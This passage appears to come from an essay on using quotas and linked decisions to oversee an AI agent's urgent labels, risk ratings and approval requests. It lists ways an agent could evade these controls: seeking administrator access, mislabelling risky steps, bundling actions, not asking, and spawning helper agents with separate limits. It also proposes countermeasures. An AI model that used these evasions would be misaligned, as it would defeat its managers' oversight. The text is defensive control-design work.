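The limit will seldom match the true number exactly. If each of the 100 requests independently has a 10 percent chance of being urgent, the number of urgent ones typically differs from 10 by about 3. With 10,000 requests, it typically differs from 1,000 by about 30, a much smaller share of the total. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach what the parties could achieve if everyone told the truth.

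The proof assumes that the decisions are independent and that everyone knows how often each preference normally occurs. Emergencies often violate both assumptions. For example, a failing server can produce twenty urgent requests in an hour. The manager could let the agent exceed its limit but review why it did so. She may also not know the right limit for a new kind of task.

More importantly, the limit shows the agent's priorities, which may differ from hers. An agent that places a high priority on getting administrator access could use its urgent labels for that. The method is therefore better at stopping a well-meaning agent from exaggerating than at controlling one whose aims conflict with hers.

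The same idea could help with risk ratings. If an agent may call every step safe, its ratings give the manager no information. She could instead require it to name the five riskiest steps out of every hundred, then review those herself. A dishonest agent could still name five harmless steps, so she should also review a few of the other steps at random.

A limit on the total number of approval requests would be a mistake. The agent could stay within it by combining several actions into one request, which would bring back the package veto, or by not asking when it should. The agent could also get around a limit by starting helper agents with limits of their own, so any limit on urgent labels should apply to the whole task rather than to each agent.
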